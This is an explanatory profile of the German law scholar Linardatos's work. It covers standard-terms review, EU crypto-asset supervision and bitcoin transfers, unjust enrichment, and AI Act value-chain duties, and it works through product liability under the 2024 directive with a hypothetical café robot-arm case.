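Linardatos saw the main problem in the rule on negotiated terms. Courts do not review a clause that the parties negotiated individually, but they apply this rule strictly and clause by clause. If two companies negotiate a loan for three months and rewrite twelve clauses, the standard clauses that both considered fair can still be challenged. Gerd Krieger of the German Bar Association described the same problem to the committee and added that companies avoid it by choosing Swiss or English law. He called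 the exemption workable for finance but a step in the wrong direction, and wanted the Federal Court of Justice to change its case law.

Linardatos proposed amending the rule itself so that parties with legal advice could protect market-standard clauses from challenge by adding a clear note that they had reviewed them. He also suggested using the size of the deal as a criterion. The bill used the number of employees, which he considered a poor measure of market power.

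He reasoned that the review of standard terms protects people who are at a disadvantage when they sign, and that this disadvantage disappears once they have examined the clauses with a lawyer. But his case against the exemption relied partly on the weak bargaining position of small firms, which a lawyer can do little to change. The payment firm may understand page 31 perfectly and still have to sign the note to get the contract. A minimum deal size would keep many such contracts under review, so his proposal seems to need one.

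Committees of the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, also wanted a narrower exemption, and their *Empfehlungen* (2023) suggested limiting it to model contracts that the financial supervisor BaFin had recognised. The exemption for business between financial firms nevertheless stayed in the bill. The FDP parliamentary group's *Infopapier zum Zukunftsfinanzierungsgesetz* (2023) welcomed this in November, and the exemption is now part of the BGB. Linardatos returned to the subject in 2024 with an article in the company law journal *Die Aktiengesellschaft*.

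### Crypto-assets

Since 2024 the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCAR) has governed the issue and trading of many crypto-assets. Its strictest rules apply to stablecoins, whose issuers promise a stable value by reference to a currency or other assets. The regulation applies directly, but each member state has to decide which authority supervises the market and what powers it has. Germany did this in the Crypto Markets Supervision Act (KMAG), which Hochschule Fulda's *New legal commentary on the Crypto Markets Supervision Act* (2025) calls a sister law to the German Banking Act.

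Linardatos edited a commentary on the KMAG with Dominik Skauradszun of Fulda, and Nomos published it in early March 2025. German legal commentaries explain a statute section by section, and judges and supervisors use them for reference. They can be particularly influential when a statute is new and few judgments exist.

Linardatos also announced contributions for spring 2025 to two works on MiCAR itself, a commentary edited by Philipp Maume and a handbook. His handbook chapter is about the exclusion of non-fungible tokens (NFTs). MiCAR does not apply to crypto-assets that are unique and not interchangeable. A token for a single painting is clearly excluded. If a company sells 10,000 numbered tokens with nearly identical pictures, the numbers alone do not make each token unique, and MiCAR's recitals treat a large series as a sign that the tokens are interchangeable.

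These are questions of supervision. Linardatos had earlier written about what happens legally when someone transfers a bitcoin, a private law question that MiCAR leaves open. Some German lawyers regard the transfer as a purely factual act (Realakt), like moving a box. Linardatos calls this a "myth" in the title of an essay on how property law could deal with cryptocurrencies.

The difference matters if, for example, a 16-year-old swaps a bitcoin for a motorbike without her parents' consent. If the transfer is a factual act, it is effective despite her age, and she only has a claim against the buyer for the bitcoin's return. If it requires a valid declaration, the bitcoin may still be legally hers, which would help her if the buyer became insolvent. The second view is difficult because the BGB's property rules apply to physical objects. In 2021 the German legislature solved this problem for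 electronic securities by providing that they count as things, but there is no such rule for bitcoin. Linardatos has also commented on two sections of the 2021 act.

### Unjust enrichment and textbooks

The 16-year-old's claim for the return of the bitcoin falls under the law of unjust enrichment (sections 812 to 822 BGB), which requires someone who has obtained something without a legal ground to give it back. The principle is simple but becomes difficult to apply when three parties are involved, as in almost all bank transfers.

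Linardatos wrote a note on a 2015 Federal Court of Justice judgment about unauthorised payments, and two others on similar disputes in lower courts. The judgment allowed a bank to claim directly from the recipient of such a payment, even if the recipient did not know that the authorisation was missing. For example, if a bank paid a landlord €900 that a tenant owed, but without the tenant's authorisation, it had to refund the tenant and could claim the €900 from the landlord.

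Unjust enrichment is now the largest part of his general private law work. He took over an established collection of 20 problems from Karl-Heinz Gursky in 2023 and published a 157-page introduction in 2024. He is also writing on all eleven BGB sections on unjust enrichment for *Staudinger*, a multi-volume commentary on the code. His commentary on six of them went online in July 2024, and he planned the rest for 2025. In another reference work, he continues a chapter of about 90 pages by Marietta Auer, the critic of legal capacity for software agents.

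Linardatos has written a textbook on commercial law with Georg Bitter, his former supervisor in Mannheim. He also wrote *Recht der Digitalisierung* (2025), a book of practice cases with solutions for students of digital law, with David Roth-Isigkeit and Christian Rückert. Roth-Isigkeit works on public law and Rückert on criminal law, so together the three cover the main branches of German legal education.

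## Work on the EU AI Act and product liability since 2021

Much of what Linardatos has published on AI since the habilitation thesis deals with the EU's AI Act and its reform of product liability.

### A consultation and a guest article

Linardatos lists a submission to the European Commission's public consultation on adapting civil liability to the digital age and AI. He dates it January 2021, but the consultation ran from October 2021 to January 2022, so the submission probably dates from January 2022.

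In September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives. One extended product liability to software and became law in 2024. The other would have made it easier to prove fault-based claims when an AI system causes harm. In the introduction to Ebers, Gsell and colleagues' *Neue europäische Produkthaftung* (2025), Clemens Danda notes that the second proposal failed and expects the first directive to have a broad influence on legal thinking as a result.

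On 27 July 2021 Linardatos wrote a guest article about deepfakes for the legal news site Legal Tribune Online. The question in its title is whether deepfakes mean "the end of reliability". Deepfakes are realistic but artificial pictures, videos or voices. The Commission's draft AI Act required people who made them with AI to disclose that they were not genuine. Karaboga, in *Die Regulierung von Deepfakes auf EU-Ebene*, pointed out that people who want to deceive others will not label their own forgeries, and that the draft put no labelling duty on the companies that sell the software.

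The final act also requires those companies to mark artificial content in a machine-readable way. The transparency rules apply from 2 August 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Labelling requirements under the AI Act*.

### The AI Act and the value chain

The AI Act is mainly safety law. It imposes duties on companies to prevent harm, and authorities can fine companies that ignore these duties, but it gives an injured person no claim to compensation. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as programs that select job applicants.

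Linardatos first wrote about the draft AI Act in a 2022 article in the journal *GPR*, presented as "a (critical) look" at it. He then contributed the sections on quality control, correction mechanisms and codes of conduct to Hilgendorf and Roth-Isigkeit's *Die neue Verordnung der EU zur Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2023). His article in *ZDiW* the same year covers conformity assessment and corrective measures. In a conformity assessment, the provider of a high-risk system verifies that it meets the legal requirements before selling it, in many cases without an outside examiner. A provider that later finds a fault must repair, disable or recall the system.

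These duties raise the question of who the provider is when several companies have worked on a system. Linardatos took this up in a 2024 *ZIP* article whose title translates as "High-risk AI systems and the shifting of responsibility in the value chain". The central rule is Article 25 of the act, under which a company that did not develop a system can become its provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or giving an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

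Suppose a company sells a camera program that counts cars for traffic statistics, and a town uses it to control traffic lights. An occasional miscount was harmless before, but now it may send a car into a cyclist's path. Because the town changed the program's purpose, it becomes the provider and must do the required paperwork and testing, although it did not write the program. The company is no longer the provider of the town's system, but it must still supply information and technical help unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

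Danda sees a tension here with product liability law, under which courts consider a product's foreseeable use as well as its intended purpose. If towns often connect such programs to traffic lights, the cyclist may have a claim against the company even though the AI Act has moved responsibility to the town.

The act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most duties concerning high-risk AI systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and traffic control. Under that timetable, the duties discussed in the *ZIP* article would not yet apply in December 2026.

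### Directors who take advice from software

Linardatos also returned to the question of directors who rely on a program's recommendation. He posted his paper *AI-rendered Advice and Management Decisions* on the SSRN repository in 2022. In April 2023 he listed a further draft of about 22 pages, on the liability of a stock corporation's board when its expertise comes from information technology.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2011 that directors may rely on an outside expert's advice if they chose someone independent and qualified, provided all the relevant facts, and checked the answer for plausibility. The last condition is hard to meet if the advice comes from a program that produces only a score for a takeover target, such as 0.83, without reasons. A language model will produce reasons on request, but they may not reflect how it reached its answer.

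### A new product liability directive

On 9 December 2025 Linardatos lectured at the University of Salzburg on what the 2024 Product Liability Directive means for data services. *Digitale Dienste analog gedacht?* (Linardatos 2025) starts with weaknesses of the older law that are largely familiar from the thesis, such as the exclusion of data services. Another weakness is that the old rules assessed a product as it was when it left the factory, which does not suit a product that keeps learning.

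Few people had used those rules. Linardatos cites a figure of 547 product liability actions in the EU between 2000 and 2016, or about 32 a year.

The new directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The German text originally read "after 9 December", which would have excluded that day, and the Europäische Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this in May 2026. Older products remain under the old rules, so both sets of rules will apply for years.

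Germany has to turn the directive into national law by the same date. The government's bill, which the Bundestag published, would replace the Product Liability Act of 1989 with a new version and take effect on 9 December 2026. The cabinet adopted the bill on 17 December 2025. The Bundestag held the first reading on 4 March 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026), and the bill was still in parliament that June, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act* (2026). The deadline matters to injured people because they cannot sue a private company under a directive alone.

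### Software, related services and training data

The directive treats all software as a product, however the customer gets it. Linardatos gives the example of speech recognition that runs on the maker's server. The directive also covers digital manufacturing files, such as design files for 3D printing. It does not cover pure information, including e-books and source code.

The directive also generally excludes services, but it treats a related service as a component. This is a digital service so connected with a product that the product's functions or safety depend on it. The recitals give the example of traffic data for a navigation system, which Linardatos considers imprecise. In his view, whether a service matters for product liability depends on how the product uses it. For example, late traffic data may delay a driver using a phone by ten minutes, but they could cause a crash if a vehicle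 relies on them to steer.

Linardatos does not regard training data as software, because a computer cannot execute them, and he thinks the wording of the directive also prevents courts from treating them as manufacturing files. In his view, a company that sells a collection of street photographs to a carmaker is therefore not selling a product under the directive. But if the car keeps learning from new data after the sale, he would apply the directive to those data, because supplying them resembles a related service.

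A product's maker can be liable for bad training data even when the data's supplier is not, because the maker is responsible for the finished product. Linardatos points out that legal safety requirements help to define what the public may expect of a product, and gives the AI Act's rules on data governance as an example.

The maker's responsibility also lasts longer. Under the old law, a maker could defend itself by showing that the defect arose after the product left the factory. Under the new law, courts also consider the period when the maker still controls the product, for instance because it can send updates. The maker cannot use the old defence if the harm results from a related service, an update or a missing safety update within its control.

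### Easier proof

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them. But if the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The company can ask for evidence from the claimant in return.

Several presumptions reduce the burden further, and the company can rebut each of them:

- The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements, or if it obviously malfunctions in normal use. Linardatos notes that not every malfunction can be relevant.
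- Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the harm if harm of this kind is typical of such a defect.
- If proof remains excessively difficult for technical or scientific reasons despite disclosure, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both. The claimant only has to show that they are likely.

Linardatos emphasizes the low threshold in the last rule with an exclamation mark. German courts normally require the judge's full conviction, but he reads the directive as not requiring even a predominant probability. He asks whether claimants might overuse the rule. That seems a real risk with AI, where almost any case is technically complex, and the extent of the risk depends largely on how strictly courts interpret "excessively difficult".

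### A robot arm with the wrong coordinates

Linardatos opened the lecture with four lines of program code for a robot arm. They set a target position, move the arm there, stop it and delete the target, but they don't check whether the target is correct.

This hypothetical case is not from the lecture. A café uses a robot arm to hand out coffee. The arm's maker built in an outside company's online service, which supplies the position of each cup. The service sends coordinates that are 30 centimetres off, and the arm swings across the counter, breaks a customer's wrist and knocks her laptop to the floor. Her losses are €9,000 for the injury and €1,400 for the laptop, which she uses privately and for work.

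The arm cannot find a cup without the service, so the service is a related service and therefore a component. The maker chose to build the service in, so it legally has control over it, even though it cannot change the service's data. The customer can point to an obvious malfunction, so the court presumes a defect. A broken wrist is a typical result of a robot arm swinging the wrong way. The customer can claim the full €10,400 from the maker.

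She can also sue the provider of the position service as the maker of a defective component. Each owes her the full sum, but she can collect it only once, and they settle their shares between themselves. If a hacker altered the coordinates through a security flaw, this would not reduce the maker's liability to her. If the maker were based outside the EU, she could sue the importer, among others.

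The laptop is covered because only items used exclusively for work are excluded. Data is excluded if it was used for work at all, so she can claim for destroyed holiday photographs but not for a spreadsheet that she also used in her job. If the café owner had replaced the position service with a cheaper one without the maker's consent, the replacement would not be under the maker's control. She would have to show that the arm itself was defective, for example because it accepted impossible coordinates without a check.

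### The five theses

Linardatos ended the lecture with five theses:

1. The directive concentrates liability on the final manufacturer, which is also responsible for defects in related services that it did not develop but deliberately made accessible through its product. The aim is to make injured people's claims more effective.
2. The reason is that control and liability belong together. Control has a wide meaning here: the manufacturer need not be able to change the service, and it is enough that it increases a danger by letting the service reach into the physical world through its product.
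3. Cybersecurity has become a central part of product safety, with requirements for both products and digital services. They are meant to protect the entire value chain and the digital infrastructure.
4. Providers of digital services will have to build up expertise in product liability. They also face a considerable burden in court, although they do not necessarily know more about the product than the injured person does.
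5. The directive does not create a general liability for information. Information matters for product liability depending on its use, and if a machine can execute it, so that one error can cause the same harm many times.

The second thesis stretches the ordinary meaning of control, since the maker of the café's robot arm could not have corrected the coordinates. Linardatos justifies this by arguing that typically only the manufacturer has an overview of the whole product. The maker could have programmed the arm to reject a target outside the counter, whereas the provider of the position service may not know that its coordinates move an arm.

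This also supports the fourth thesis. Rules that ease proof usually rest on the idea that the company has the information and the injured person does not. That is true of the arm's maker but less clear for the position service, which faces the same presumptions.

The fifth thesis fits a 2021 judgment of the European Court of Justice. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A human reader may doubt or ignore such advice, but every robot arm running a program with a wrong coordinate will follow that coordinate.

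The case is harder when a doctor makes a wrong diagnosis because of a faulty AI analysis, since software produces the information and a human acts on it. Linardatos does not think this requires a general liability for information. He argues that contractual liability applies, that such systems are medical devices with their own strict safety requirements, and that the directive's recital on life-sustaining devices gives no sign that legislators intended to go further. The contract argument is the weakest, because the patient's contract is with the doctor or hospital, and a doctor who reasonably trusted the analysis may not have been negligent. This argument is stronger if section 278 BGB applies to machines by analogy, as Linardatos argued in his thesis.

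### The gaps of 2021 after the directive

In the thesis, Linardatos found four main gaps in the manufacturer's liability. The directive closes them to different degrees:

| Gap in 2021 | Change under the directive | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Development risks | The defence survives, but the relevant period now includes the time during which the maker controls the product | Harm from defects that science could not yet detect, unless a member state removes the defence for certain products |
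| Hardware and software from different companies | The final manufacturer is liable for components within its control | Systems that users assemble themselves from separate products |
| Data services | Related services count as components | Pure information and services on which no product depends |
| Monitoring and upgrades | A maker is liable if a safety update within its control is missing | Nobody can demand the update itself under the directive |

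In the last row, Linardatos speaks of an *Obliegenheit*, a requirement that nobody can enforce but that has consequences for a maker who ignores it. A customer cannot sue to get the update, but the maker is liable if the missing update leads to an injury.

The directive does not adopt the thesis's proposal of strict liability for users. A café owner who knows that children reach across the counter on Saturdays could put up a screen, for example, but is liable to a passer-by only for negligence. The manufacturer's overview of the product does not replace this knowledge of how it is used.

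The directive also doesn't solve much of the problem that the electronic person was meant to address. The pedestrian hit by the pavement robot would now have a better claim against the maker of the navigation software, but the companies behind the robot would still have to spend as much on dividing the liability among themselves.

Linardatos does not seem to have pursued the idea of the electronic person in print. None of the post-thesis titles on his January 2025 list mentions it, and neither do the Salzburg slides. He may not have given it up, since most of these works explain legislation that does not provide for an electronic person. The directive does give injured people one main party to claim against, as he wanted, but that party is the manufacturer, not a new legal person.
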